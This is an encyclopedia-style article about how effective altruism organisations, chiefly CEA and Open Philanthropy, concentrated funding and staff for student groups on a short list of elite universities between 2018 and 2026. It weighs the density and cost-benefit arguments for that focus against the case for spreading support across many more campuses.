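# Concentration of effective altruism group-building on elite universities

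## Which universities were chosen, and what support they received

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and encourage people to give money or choose careers accordingly. Student groups have long been one of the main ways people join. Since about 2020, the organisations that fund and advise those groups have put extra staff time and money into a short list of universities, including Oxford, Harvard and Stanford, because they expect their graduates to become unusually influential. Members have argued about this ever since. Some want the support spread over many more campuses, and some object that courting elite universities makes the movement elitist.

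The groups are mostly small and run by students. Their standard programme is the introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course that typically lasts about eight weeks. Organisers then meet the keenest participants one to one, point them to internships and jobs, and encourage them to apply to the movement's conferences. Outside funders pay for books, snacks, banners and weekend retreats. A few groups do much more. By early 2022, one offered shared working space, seminars, a talk and a social every week of term, and about seventy people came regularly.

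The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the main organisation that supports the groups, counts "highly engaged" people rather than attendance. These are people who understand EA principles, reason well and take significant action, such as changing their career plans. CEA's university team gave several reasons for focusing on students: they are still deciding how to spend their careers, they form close friendships that make them more likely to act on their beliefs, and many universities have already selected them for talent.

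The EA Infrastructure Fund makes grants to projects that build up the movement, and Open Philanthropy (now named Coefficient Giving) is the movement's largest funder. These two funders and CEA were never fully separate, since Open Philanthropy's grants have covered part of CEA's budget for many years.

### The list of 2021

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began paying local organisers in 2018 through its Community Building Grants. City, national and university groups could apply. Grants were typically $5,000 to $100,000 and, according to CEA's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019), were mainly for groups moving from volunteers to full-time, paid organisers. The programme soon grew too large for its staff to manage. CEA closed it to new applications in August 2020 and reopened it in 2021 for selected locations only.

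For universities, "selected" meant being on CEA's list of "focus universities". The first version, which CEA gave in reply to a reader's question, had sixteen universities and nineteen groups (Harvard, for example, had separate groups for undergraduates, graduate students and law students). CEA had added Brown by the time it announced the new grant rules later that year. The table lists the seventeen universities and the number of full-time-equivalent organisers CEA recorded at each in mid-November 2021 (two half-time organisers count as one). The last column marks the universities that CEA picked again in 2024 for a pilot programme.

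| University | Country | Organisers, November 2021 | Pilot university from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | UK | 3.5 | Yes |
| Oxford | UK | 2 | Yes |
| California, Berkeley | US | 1.9 | Yes |
| Yale | US | 1.9 | Yes |
| Harvard | US | 1.375 | Yes |
| Stanford | US | 1.3 | Yes |
| MIT | US | 1.125 | Yes |
| Columbia | US | 1 | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | US | 0.875 | Yes |
| London School of Economics | UK | 0.75 | No |
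| Swarthmore College | US | 0.75 | No |
| Brown | US | 0.25 | No |
| Georgetown | US | 0.25 | No |
| Chicago | US | 0.15 | Yes |
| Caltech | US | 0 | No |
| Hong Kong | Hong Kong | 0 | No |
| Princeton | US | 0 | No |

CEA chose the universities mainly for their record of producing highly influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to university rankings, location in regions whose global influence was growing fast, the EA group's past record, and the quality of the group's leaders and plans, but it published no formula for weighing these factors.

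CEA chose universities mainly by what their alumni had gone on to do, in many cases decades ago, whether or not those alumni were involved in effective altruism. When one reader proposed UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and Cornell, citing rankings and strength in AI, a staff member promised to look into what their undergraduates had gone on to do. For cities and countries, CEA instead picked places that already had the most highly engaged people, reasoning that large communities should have a paid organiser before small ones did.

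Thirteen of the chosen universities were American, three were British and one was in Hong Kong. None were in continental Europe, although seven of its countries and the city of Berlin were on the parallel list of places for city and national grants. None were in India either, the one country where CEA felt confident that building up an EA presence was a high priority for the movement's global growth.

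CEA continued to pay the running costs of groups anywhere, and offered them online materials, a newsletter, advice by call or message, and introductions to other organisers. But organisers at universities off the list, such as Cornell, could no longer get a salary from CEA. It referred them to the EA Infrastructure Fund for salary funding, and the fund agreed to judge their applications. CEA said it expected to lengthen the list as its capacity grew, and that starting with few universities would let it test its methods first. Some months later the list still had seventeen universities.

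### Campus Specialists and the planned campus centres

In autumn 2021 CEA replaced the grants at focus universities with more ambitious support. CEA itself was severely critical of the grants, which had lasted only a year at a time. This made planning hard and left some organisers anxious about losing their income and vocation if they fell short of standards nobody had explained to them. Some had funding only for part-time work and needed a second job. CEA had also lacked a clear strategy for what a university group should achieve.

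The new post, Campus Specialist, was a full-time job at CEA lasting at least two years. CEA offered recruits without work experience $66,900 to $80,000 a year in the United States and £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain. The job also included health insurance, a £2,000 allowance for personal development, and the freedom to spend 30% of working hours on other projects. If CEA had to dismiss someone early, it would pay six months' salary. Students could take similar part-time paid internships. Specialists had to work at a focus university but did not need to have studied at one.

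Each specialist was to found or enlarge a "Campus Centre", a mature group with an office, a team of full-time staff and dozens of engaged students. CEA wanted at least a dozen of these at the world's top universities by 2024, each helping eight or more people a year begin careers on what the movement regards as the most pressing problems. It left the methods open, so one centre might run a course for future development economists and another a training camp in machine learning and AI safety (work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems). A bold specialist might persuade the university to adopt a programme for new students as an official option. The plan rested on an estimate that a good specialist could create tens of millions of dollars of value a year.

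Universities on the list were eligible for intensive support but had not necessarily received it yet. The staffing figures in the table add up to about seventeen full-time equivalents, an average of one per university, but most universities had less than that. Cambridge and Oxford had nearly a third of the total, while Caltech, Princeton and Hong Kong had nobody. CEA thought that each of the seventeen universities could use at least two full-time people, and only Cambridge and Oxford had that many.

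### How CEA divided its attention and money

Soon after the launch, a member of the Campus Specialist team told a reader that focus universities received around half of the attention of CEA's groups team and less than half of its grant funding, and that CEA had no plan to stop supporting other groups. A separate team supported all university groups regardless of ranking. It was also launching the University Group Accelerator Program, which helped part-time organisers start new groups and would give extra help to about twenty universities that semester. City and national groups had their own grants.

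The team gave around half of its attention to the 17 focus universities, at a time when CEA was hoping to support more than 200 universities. If CEA had reached exactly 200, the other 183 would have shared the remaining half with every city and national group. The average focus university would then have received more than ten times as much staff attention as the average university off the list. Money was less concentrated than staff time, though CEA gave no exact share for it.

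In the same discussion, a reader asked what CEA meant by telling applicants that they could be running a multi-million-dollar budget within three years, since that seemed to be about ten times the budget of the largest national EA organisations. The staff member was "pretty confident" that CEA would fund a specialist who had a good use for $3 million a year in 2025, and thought someone probably would have one. The money might pay for salaries for a team of ten, large retreats, prestigious scholarships, rented space, or seed funding for students' projects. One group was already looking to spend about $1 million a year, partly on online programmes that also served people elsewhere.

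Another commenter, who spoke for One for the World (a charity that also works on campuses), multiplied this out to between $17 million and $54 million a year for the seventeen schools, or $1 million to a little over $3 million per campus, and worried that CEA would dwarf every other organisation there. Those totals were based on what CEA had said it would be willing to pay if good projects turned up, not on a budget or actual spending, and the programme ended long before 2025.

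### Open Philanthropy takes over, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 CEA ended the Campus Specialist programme, its internships and all its other work for focus universities. The head of the groups team said that the team had tried to serve too many kinds of group at once, and that organisers at top universities were getting more value from other organisations' help than from CEA's. She said that the change was about who did the funding, not the worth of the work, and that CEA, Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund were all as excited about focus universities as before.

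CEA sent organisers who wanted pay to two new schemes at Open Philanthropy. The Century Fellowship was small and selective. It offered two years of support, with more than $100,000 a year in funding, to people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future, and Open Philanthropy intended it partly for exceptionally strong full-time organisers. The University Organizer Fellowship was the ordinary route. Open Philanthropy set its starting rates by country and by whether the organiser was still an undergraduate:

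| Full-time annual rate | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | $45,000–$80,000 | £31,800–£47,800 |
| Everyone else | $60,000–$95,000 | £35,800–£55,900 |

Most student organisers work part-time and got a proportion of this. By late 2024 the advertised rate for a part-time undergraduate in the United States was between $21 and $27 an hour. Groups could also ask for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

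Formally, the new fellowship ended the special status of the focus universities. Bergal and Zabel, who introduced it for Open Philanthropy, were willing to fund organisers at any college or university, including those outside the United States and Britain. They would relax their standards somewhat for groups in remote places, where the ideas were less well known and a stronger organiser was unlikely to come along soon. The money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, which funds work on the long-run future, and could now support groups about AI safety, forecasting or rationality as well as effective altruism. The fellowship did not include hands-on help such as mentors or retreats. In the first months, Bergal and Zabel offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers they had evaluated.

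The EA Infrastructure Fund then stopped funding most university groups and directed applicants to Open Philanthropy and CEA, as it announced in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*. For about two years, a single funder decided on most pay for student organisers, whatever their university.

*University Organizer Fellowship*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's grants database, lists a total of about $7.58 million for 2022 to 2025 and names well over a hundred universities and local groups. These include every one of the seventeen focus universities except Hong Kong, as well as Louisiana State, Hanoi University of Science and Technology, the University of Nigeria and Lupane State in Zimbabwe. The entry doesn't break the total down by university, so it doesn't show whether the money was spread as widely as the list of recipients. A full-time team at one campus could easily have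 cost as much as small grants to twenty others.

Over roughly three years, the main source of pay for organisers everywhere gave out less than half of the lowest figure the commenter had derived from CEA's plans for a single year at seventeen schools. The comparison is not exact, because the total excludes the Century Fellowship, CEA's own costs and any separate grants to organisations that work with students. Even so, these exclusions are unlikely to account for spending on anything like the scale people discussed after the Campus Specialist launch.

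CEA's university team spent these years mostly on new groups and offered little to established ones, including those at famous universities. In late 2023, it merged the accelerator into a broader Organiser Support Programme. This provided three weeks of mentoring and workshops before a semester, and support often continued through the semester. At the same time, the team stopped guaranteeing stipends to organisers of new groups because it believed the money would do more good elsewhere. CEA reported that 189 organisers from 34 countries took part in the programme in 2024.

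### The ten pilot universities

In the summer of 2024, CEA brought back its short list, with fewer universities than before. It offered additional help to groups at eight American and two British universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Joris, McCurdy and Dial (2024) presented the plan that October in *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*. CEA's thinking had hardly changed since 2021. It used "top universities" to mean institutions that consistently graduate many future "influential leaders, thinkers, and philanthropists", and it hoped that each of the ten groups would eventually produce at least eight highly engaged people a year.

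All ten had been on the 2021 list. CEA kept every university that had at least 0.875 of a full-time organiser in November 2021, but only Chicago among the eight that had less. It dropped Princeton and Caltech, whose alumni records are hardly weaker than Pennsylvania's. A functioning group may have counted for more in 2024 than CEA's official definition of a top university suggests. Alternatively, the universities with the most promising students may have attracted organisers first, in which case the students would explain both the staffing and the selection. CEA's definition doesn't show which explanation is right.

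The support differed from what Campus Specialists had received, and included no campus offices or teams of ten. Fifteen organisers from the ten groups joined a tailored version of the Organiser Support Programme, which began in July, earlier than the ordinary one. The American groups also had a retreat in August to meet their mentors and plan the semester. In its *Strategy Lead* notice, the Centre for Effective Altruism advertised for one person to lead the work, at a salary of $106,667 to $152,849.

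In December 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would hand the funding of EA groups back to CEA and stop paying new undergraduate organisers of any kind of group. In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) described the decision to stop paying new organisers as a close call. Surveys of funded organisers had found that stipends made them work longer hours and feel more effective, and that some could not have organised without the money. The surveys also found that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments. Rose thought that organisers who already had to explain unconventional ideas should not also have to defend their pay.

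At the end of 2024, CEA took over the expenses of EA groups but not the part-time pay, though it promised to look into offering some. By then it was also paying the movement's two full-time organisers of EA university groups. CEA had once hoped that a dozen centres would have full-time teams by 2024.

### The position in 2026

EA and AI safety student groups now receive funding separately. Open Philanthropy closed its university programme on 22 July 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* page directs EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that began inside CEA. Kairos offers AI safety groups both money and mentoring through a scheme announced, also on 22 July, in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025). The old Community Building Grants continue only for city and national groups and, according to the EA Forum's *EA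 Community Building Grants* page, are closed to new applicants.

CEA still supports groups in two tiers. Groups anywhere can apply for expenses, which CEA resumed paying after a pause, and for the Organiser Support Programme, which took applications again for spring 2026. The pilot universities have their own programme, and CEA reports their results separately from those of groups in its wider scheme. Zach and Oscar, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, wrote in their 2026 progress report that CEA had prioritised some programmes with a high density of talent, including the pilot universities, even though these added relatively few people to its headline numbers.

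The pilot's cost is hard to establish. CEA spent $21.8 million on its operations in 2025, but that also covers conferences, websites and an office building. In 2024 a reader asked for the total spent on university groups, partly to judge the priority given to what he called "super-elite universities". He learned that staff and group expenses were the largest items but did not get a figure. Staff numbers allow a rough guess. When CEA was recruiting the pilot's leader, its whole university team was fewer than three full-time people. If they had all worked only on the ten pilot universities, each campus would have had less than a third of one person's time.

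## The case for concentrating on a few universities

Supporters of focusing on a few universities argue that a skilled organiser's time achieves the most there. They believe that a small number of people do most of the good in the world, and that students who could become such people are unusually common at these universities. These students are still choosing their values and careers. Because few people are good at running groups, supporters conclude that each good organiser should work where promising students are most concentrated, even if most promising students are elsewhere.

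Joris, who ran CEA's university team in 2024, acknowledged in a comment on the pilot plan he wrote with colleagues that most of the talented people the movement would want are not at these few institutions. It saddened him that a small part of the population had such outsized opportunities to shape the world, but he thought CEA should still try to reach the people who had them. He estimated that from May to October that year, the team spent about 20% of its time on the pilot universities and at least 30% on broad support for groups.

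### Exceptional people and where they study

Science is a well-measured example of a field in which a few people do much of the work. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) finds that the most productive tenth of authors in some disciplines often account for more than half of all output, when articles in prestigious journals are given more weight. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) measures productivity instead of raw output, and finds a power law among the top 20% and the top 1% of researchers. Extreme cases are much more common under a power law than under a bell curve, so the very best researchers can be far more productive than the merely excellent.

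There is no measurement of how much good people do comparable to that of the papers they publish. Members of the movement mostly reason from examples. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, suggests in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that one member in a senior White House job might achieve as much as thousands of others.

Even if that is right, a short list makes sense only if someone can predict where the exceptional people will be. Rethink Priorities' *Meta coordination forum 2024 talent need survey* asked 25 people who help run the movement to compare recruits from different backgrounds with a typical attendee of its main conferences, assuming equal commitment. The highest median rating was three times the typical attendee, which professors at top-20 universities and doctoral students at the three best machine learning programmes both received. These respondents evidently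 thought that choosing the right audience could triple the expected value of a recruit, far less than a factor of thousands.

Claire Zabel led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on effective altruism and in 2020 was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In a statement that CEA published with the Campus Specialist launch, she called top universities possibly the best setting for recruitment in the world. As far as she knew, "nowhere/no-when else is there such a density of extremely gifted people". They also stay together for years, at what seemed to her the critical age for taking on new values and career plans.

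One organiser can reach only a small part of a campus. Matt Reardon, who coaches student organisers, tells them in *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* (2026) that getting 2% of their university seriously involved would be a wild success. At a university of 10,000 students, that is 200 people, and an organiser will get to know far fewer than 200 well. If an organiser can have only a few dozen conversations, the proportion of exceptional students matters more than the total number on campus.

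One commenter on the Campus Specialist launch guessed that average admission test scores at the best American universities were about one standard deviation above those at the fiftieth-best. Another doubted this and asked to see the figures. If the guess is right and scores at both universities follow bell curves of the same width, about 15% of students at the best university would reach a score that only 2% reach at the fiftieth. The ratio would be larger at a higher cut-off.

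Commenters also used Nobel prizes as evidence. One cited American figures in which about a third of prizes went to people who took their first degree outside the world's top 100 universities. Another assumed, for illustration, that the top ten universities accounted for a third and the next ninety for the remaining third. Each of the top ten would then have about nine times as many laureates as each of the next ninety. This ratio is per university, so comparing the number of laureates per student would also require enrolment figures.

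Neither calculation depends on whether elite universities make people influential. Economists who study graduates' careers try to find that out, but an organiser gains just as much if the universities simply admit people who would have succeeded anywhere.

### Why recruit students at all

In its plans for 2021, CEA (2020) thought that young people were the most likely to get deeply involved, probably in part because they had more free time and were more open to new ideas. It also had a good record with students and found them easy to reach. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people with promising careers had, on average, first encountered EA ideas at college age, which fits this view.

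In a talk to students that year, Zabel pointed out that their access to able classmates and professors is very hard to replicate after graduation. She gave the example of a group of Stanford MBA students who worked with two professors, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, to set up a summer programme on existential risks.

Other recruiters also target university students. The slides of *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, a talk for prospective organisers, estimate that the consultancy McKinsey spends about $1 million per campus per year, and criticise university career offices for often not helping. On this view, students who want to do good will hear from banks and consultancies anyway, and a well-funded EA group gives them an alternative while they are still undecided.

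Students may not be the best audience. In the survey by Rethink Priorities, the median respondent rated outreach to very rich people as 7.5 times as valuable as outreach to the top 20 universities, and outreach to current policymakers as five times as valuable. The hosts had invited some respondents because they worked in communications and fundraising, which may have influenced the answers. CEA had decided in 2020 not to pursue rich donors or people in mid-career, which left its groups team to decide which students to reach.

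### The shortage of organisers

CEA wanted Campus Specialists who understood EA ideas deeply, had a record of getting other people excited about ideas, and wanted to start ambitious projects. It thought each quality was fairly common but the combination was rare.

Buck Shlegeris, who was a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund and chief technology officer of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, urged more students to try organising. In a memo that CEA quoted at the launch, he guessed that if students could organise a group, did not hate the work and attended a suitable university, there was an 80% chance that the best use of their undergraduate years would include at least one full-time year's worth of organising. The slides for prospective organisers include almost the same claim, without attribution, but with the chance given as "more than 50%".

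Shlegeris gave this advice only for groups with fewer than two full-time equivalents already working on them, which limits concentration. At November 2021 staffing levels, about 18 more full-time organisers would have brought every focus university up to two, and his advice would no longer have applied to students at any of them. The slides likewise list a "saturated" university as a reason not to organise.

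Below that limit, there is an argument for putting several people's worth of time into one campus. In the discussion of *Community builders spend too much time community building*, one commenter claimed that an organiser who works 15 hours a week probably achieves more than three times as much as one who works five. The commenter suggested that two or three people in each group make outreach their main focus while other members prepare for their careers. Another participant agreed that there was such an effect but thought it was small, and neither offered data.

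The evidence that the organiser's ability matters is better. Bergal and Zabel saw substantial differences in success even among groups at top universities, and took this as a sign that moderately better organisers could produce much better groups. They thought a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. They would gladly raise an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour if this made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong.

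CEA's favourite example was Stanford. In 2015 Stanford's group had several members who later became prominent in the movement, and Zabel had attended its meetings as a student. The leading members moved away in 2016. For a few years the group had only one active member, and nobody new became deeply engaged through it. Stanford's students were presumably as gifted as before. CEA told the story to show what the movement loses when a top university is neglected, but it equally shows that a university with many gifted students yields little for the movement without a good organiser.

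If a group's results depend on the organiser's skill multiplied by the density of promising students, the best organisers should go to the campuses where those students are most concentrated. But some of that skill is knowledge of a particular campus. CEA itself told recent graduates that they would be experts at their old universities, because they knew the culture, the friendly professors and the framings of EA that would appeal there. A specialist who moved to a focus university from somewhere else would have to learn this again.

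CEA also had to persuade people to take the job. In the launch announcement, Joan Gass, one of CEA's leaders, addressed the worry that organising would do little for a person's career. She wrote that employers in every cause area constantly asked her to recommend group leaders. She had begun her own career in management consulting, where she spent a lot of time formatting slides, and wished that a Campus Centre had been an option. The announcement also named former organisers who had gone on to do well. A reader objected that enthusiasm and hard work could explain both the organising and the later success, and CEA agreed that it should have been more careful.

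The shortage persisted after CEA's programme ended. In *Building Ideas-First EA* (2026), Reardon announced the Network for EA Support & Training, which he founded with Sarah Bluhm, formerly of CEA's university team. He would readily fund at least one full-time person at each university on his long list, but could not find enough people with the necessary judgement, sociability and work ethic. The network therefore planned to work intensively with only seven universities.

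People who accept the density argument can still disagree about which universities to focus on. Reardon's reasoning closely resembles CEA's, but his list was different. Of the thirteen institutions he most wanted to hear from, only Columbia, Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Georgetown had been focus universities. The others included Toronto, Michigan, UCLA and Northwestern. He left out Chicago, Berkeley and Yale because their groups were already thriving, and European universities because he and Bluhm are American and wanted to visit in person. In *Community building can be a great early career move*, an Oxford organiser favoured full-time organisers at universities like Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and Harvard, but was unsure whether they were worth the investment at lower-ranked ones.

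### What CEA thought an organiser was worth

At the Campus Specialist launch, CEA estimated the dollar value of the work by assuming that a very good specialist would help produce ten highly engaged people a year, each of whom would add $2 million of value a year for 40 years. It discounted future value at 20% a year, so a dollar's worth of good done in ten years counts as 16 cents today.

Forty years of value at that discount rate are worth about five times a single year's value:

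10 people × $2 million × (1 − 1.2⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.2 ≈ $100 million

This assumes that the first year's value arrives one year after recruitment. With one more year's delay, the total falls to about $83 million, close to CEA's published figure of about $80 million.

Some of the ten would have found effective altruism anyway. CEA conceded that allowing for them would reduce the $83 million figure "several-fold", but did not give a number. A threefold reduction would leave $28 million, and a fivefold reduction $17 million. CEA's summary that a specialist could create "tens of millions of dollars" of value therefore holds only if the reduction is about fourfold or less.

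The other inputs are uncertain too. The table changes one at a time, starting from $83 million.

| Input | Value behind the $83 million | Alternative | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per person per year | $2 million | $50,000–$500,000 | $2–21 million |
| Reduction for people who would have acted anyway | None | Three- to eightfold | $10–28 million |
| Year in which value first arrives | 2nd | 5th | $48 million |
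| Highly engaged people per year | 10 | 8 | $67 million |
| Length of career | 40 years | 20 years | $81 million |
| Discount rate | 20% | 10% | $178 million |

The value of each recruit matters most. The alternative range comes from 80,000 Hours, which valued a typical active member's labour at $50,000 to $500,000 a year, or $1 million to $10 million over a career. It warned that outliers drove even those figures. CEA also drew on an 80,000 Hours estimate for its $2 million figure, but that estimate was for someone in one of the *most* impactful roles. CEA thus assumed that all ten people would reach such roles, although someone can count as highly engaged without getting one.

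In Rethink Priorities' later survey, respondents estimated how much money would be as valuable to the movement as a new member. Their answers averaged about $2.0 million for someone with the lifetime potential of a typical junior employee at their organisations, and $7.3 million for the senior equivalent. CEA's estimate implies about $8 million for each undergraduate, slightly more than the average for a senior employee. The survey answers typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found the questions too hard, so the averages are weak evidence.

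The number of recruits is also optimistic. CEA thought top campuses were producing eight to ten highly engaged people a year, but that total included people who would have become engaged anyway. It also reflected the work of volunteers and any other paid staff on campus, not just that of one specialist.

Even so, the job looks worth paying for under almost any of these assumptions. Ten recruits at the average junior value would be worth about $4 million after a fivefold reduction, while the starting salary is at most $80,000. Zabel's advice depends more on the assumptions. She generally recommended that strong organisers build the movement even if they could otherwise earn enough to donate more than $500,000 a year. With the lowest figure from 80,000 Hours and a fivefold reduction, a year of organising would be worth only about $400,000, which is less than those donations.

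CEA's estimate does not by itself favour Harvard over Ohio State, because the university affects the formula only through the number and value of its recruits. If an organiser at a less selective university produced two equally valuable people a year instead of ten, that would still be worth $17 million by CEA's method, or about $3 million after a fivefold reduction. A funder with plenty of money and plenty of good organisers should pay for both. The estimate supports a short list of universities only if organisers are scarce, because then sending one to a less selective university leaves one fewer for a more selective one.

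### Countries without a clear hierarchy

Germany is a useful comparison because its universities differ much less in prestige. One reader of the launch announcement found it hard to believe that a group at a top university was clearly more impactful than one at a mediocre university, and suspected that the smaller differences in Germany explained this doubt. Departments also vary within a university, so a university with an outstanding computer science faculty may be ordinary in everything else.

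Another commenter argued that the German case supports CEA's strategy. Germany has few places where the best students gather, apart from certain subjects such as mathematics at Bonn, so organisers must look for them at many universities. No German university draws talent from around the world as Oxford or Harvard does. A third commenter said Australia was similar, because no university there is hard to enter for someone who just wants a basic arts degree. If promising students are harder to reach in such countries, organisers may achieve more with their time in Britain or the United States.

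The same commenter questioned this argument, noting that Germany and Australia both seemed to have many EA members for their populations. The lack of a hierarchy might therefore not be much of an obstacle. National membership is a crude test, since people also join through books, websites and city groups, but nobody in the discussion offered any other evidence on the point.

### The delay before outreach pays off

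Recruiting students is slow to produce results. In 2020, CEA named this as a main drawback, along with "value drift", in which people's values change and they lose interest in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2021 that the movement was using only 1–2% of the total value of its members' labour each year. The average member was 29, and about twice as many members were still building skills and credentials as were prioritising immediate impact. Most people reach peak productivity between 40 and 60, although most of the increase comes by their early thirties.

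CEA's estimate fits badly with how it chose its universities. It chose them for producing Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists, most of whom become influential in middle age or later. But at a 20% discount rate, the first ten years of a recruit's work account for 84% of its value, and work done 30 years from now is worth less than 0.5% as much as work done today. For the ten recruits to be worth $80 million by CEA's method, each would have to add $2 million a year while most of them were still in their twenties.

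Fast progress in AI makes the problem worse. In 2021 a member of the Campus Specialist team warned applicants who expected a pivotal moment within five to ten years, for example because of advanced AI, that outreach might not produce results in time. The team thought the job could still be a good choice for people who expected such AI in 15 to 20 years.

Under CEA's formula, this depends heavily on how soon recruits become useful. If their work stopped mattering after ten years, the $83 million would fall only to $67 million, because discounting already gives little weight to later years. But that assumes they are adding $2 million each by the second year. If students first needed four years to finish their degrees and find suitable jobs, and so added nothing until the fifth year, a ten-year limit would leave $32 million and a five-year limit about $8 million. Neither figure has been reduced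 to account for people who would have acted anyway.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes much faster progress, with AI systems overtaking the best human AI researchers in 2027. That is early compared with other forecasts. If it is right, a student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate about three years too late to influence that step, and CEA's pilot groups will barely have reached their June 2027 target by then.

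Reardon started his network in 2026 anyway, and his reasons depend less on speed. He thinks the movement's most energetic members have turned almost entirely to AI, and he wants student groups to sustain a broader community that looks for other important problems. He does not measure the groups by how quickly their members find jobs.

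## The case for spreading support across more universities

Many critics of the short list agree with CEA that a few people may do much of the good in the world, and that student groups can find some of them early. But they argue that most able students attend universities CEA never listed, and that the first organiser at one of those may achieve more than an extra organiser at Oxford.

### Where high scorers enrol

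In *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*, Bergman (2022) looked at what happened to applicants with excellent test scores. He had just graduated from Georgetown, after five colleges more selective than Georgetown had rejected him. He still had access to his old high school's database of past applications, which listed each anonymous student's grades, test scores and admissions results.

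He selected students who had applied to Harvard, Princeton, Yale, MIT or Stanford between 2018 and 2021 and had scored at least 1560 out of 1600 on the SAT or 35 out of 36 on the ACT, the two main American admission tests. Only about one test taker in 200 scores that high, and even at these five universities only about a quarter of students do.

Yale admitted 24% of these applicants, the highest rate of the five universities. Bergman could not tell how many students were rejected by all five. If the universities decided independently, 57.6% of students who applied to all of them would get at least one offer, which implies an average admission rate of about 16%. But the universities look for similar things, so some students get several offers and others get none. If the offers overlapped completely, only the 24% admitted to Yale would get an offer. Bergman guessed that the true figure was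 about 35%, which would leave nearly two thirds of these students without an offer.

He then compared the score ranges that colleges publish. The median score at Harvard and Princeton was 1510, and at about 50 American colleges at least a quarter of students had done as well. At about 85 colleges, at least a quarter had reached 1460, Harvard's 25th percentile. The University of Maryland, which ranked 59th and admitted 49% of applicants, was one of these. Scores fall more slowly down the rankings for a college's best students than for its weakest, so famous universities differ from good ones mainly in having fewer weak students.

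The admissions data come from one public school in a fairly wealthy area with an unusual number of high achievers, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Test scores also leave out much of what admissions officers see, such as research, competitions and projects. The SAT is too easy to separate the best students from the very good ones. According to one reader, about 4,500 students a year score 1570 or more. Another reader noticed that one chart seemed to give Penn State the University of Pennsylvania's scores, and Bergman agreed.

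The choice of universities matters more to the argument about CEA than any of this. Bergman counted offers from five universities, but CEA's 2021 list had thirteen in the United States. A student rejected by all five could still have gone to another on the list, such as Columbia, Chicago, Brown or Georgetown, which Bergman attended. His data show that many top scorers get no offer from the five most famous universities, but not how many get none from any university on CEA's list.

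### Density, numbers and coverage

Bergman's readers pointed out that his figures did not directly answer CEA's question. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- **Density** is the share of a campus's students who are able, by whatever standard the recruiter uses.
- **Number** is how many able students the campus has, or its size multiplied by its density.
- **Coverage** is the share of all the country's able students who attend that campus.

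An invented example shows how they come apart. Suppose a country has 100,000 able students.

| Invented example | Small elite college | Large state university |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| Density | 50% | 10% |
| Number of able students | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Coverage | 3% | 4% |

The state university has more able students than the elite college, although they are a fifth as common there. An organiser who meets 200 students at random will meet about 100 able ones at the elite college and 20 at the state university. Someone choosing between the two campuses should therefore compare the proportion of able students, as one reader argued against Bergman. The total number matters more for outreach that takes little effort per person, such as a mass email or a public lecture.

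Groups at both campuses would miss 93% of the country's able students. A movement that wants to reach the rest needs other methods, such as online courses, media coverage, or conferences that select their own participants. Bergman's admissions data are a reason to doubt that any short list of campuses can be enough, but they are only weak evidence about which campuses should be on it.

The density of able students matters less if they seek out EA groups themselves. Another reader argued that EA groups attract a certain kind of student, so organisers don't meet people at random. If able students in the example were five times as likely as others to attend, about 167 of 200 attendees at the elite college would be able students, compared with 71 of 200 at the state university. The elite college's advantage would fall from fivefold to a little over twofold.

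Organisers can also look for parts of a large university where able students are concentrated. Many American state universities have an honours college, a selective programme with its own admissions. If the invented state university had one with 2,000 students, half of them able, an organiser who worked only there would find the same proportion of able students as at the elite college.

### What one more organiser would add

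CEA's estimate of the value of its work is a good argument for breadth. It implies that each highly engaged recruit is worth about $8 million, or $1.6 million after a fivefold reduction for people who would have acted anyway. The starting salary was at most $80,000. A campus that produced one such recruit a year would therefore repay the salary about twenty times over, and one recruit every twenty years would be enough to break even.

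Those figures depend on CEA's assumption that a recruit adds $2 million of value a year. With one recruit a year and the same fivefold reduction, the salary pays for itself if the recruit adds at least $100,000 a year. Most of the $50,000 to $500,000 range that 80,000 Hours gave for a typical active member is above that threshold, but the low end is below it.

In *We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups*, four community builders objected to the whole method. They thought people confused being highly engaged with being highly impactful. A student who attends every event and reads everything has shown commitment but not necessarily competence. They also doubted how much credit a group deserves when mentors, internships and other organisations all influence the same person. If they are right, the case for spreading support weakens more than the case for concentrating it.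 For example, if every recruit's value were divided by fifty, a campus with ten recruits a year would still be worth funding, but a campus with one would no longer be worth its organiser's salary.

Diminishing returns are a separate reason to spread support. David M, a commenter on the EA Forum, accepted that a funder with limited capacity has to draw a line somewhere, but he thought this could not justify very large funding gaps between universities. Someone who keeps adding money at Oxford before giving the first dollar to a mid-ranked university must believe Oxford is a far better place for group-building.

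His argument is strongest against the biggest sums discussed in 2021, which reached $3 million a year for a single campus. Even $1 million would pay the starting salaries of at least twelve Campus Specialists. When asked whether millions on one campus could do more good than community building in ten countries, a CEA staff member replied in the launch discussion that CEA supported both, and that the campus spending should instead be compared with the least valuable thing the movement was already paying for. But by that standard, every campus where spending would do more good than that deserves money, whatever the university's rank.

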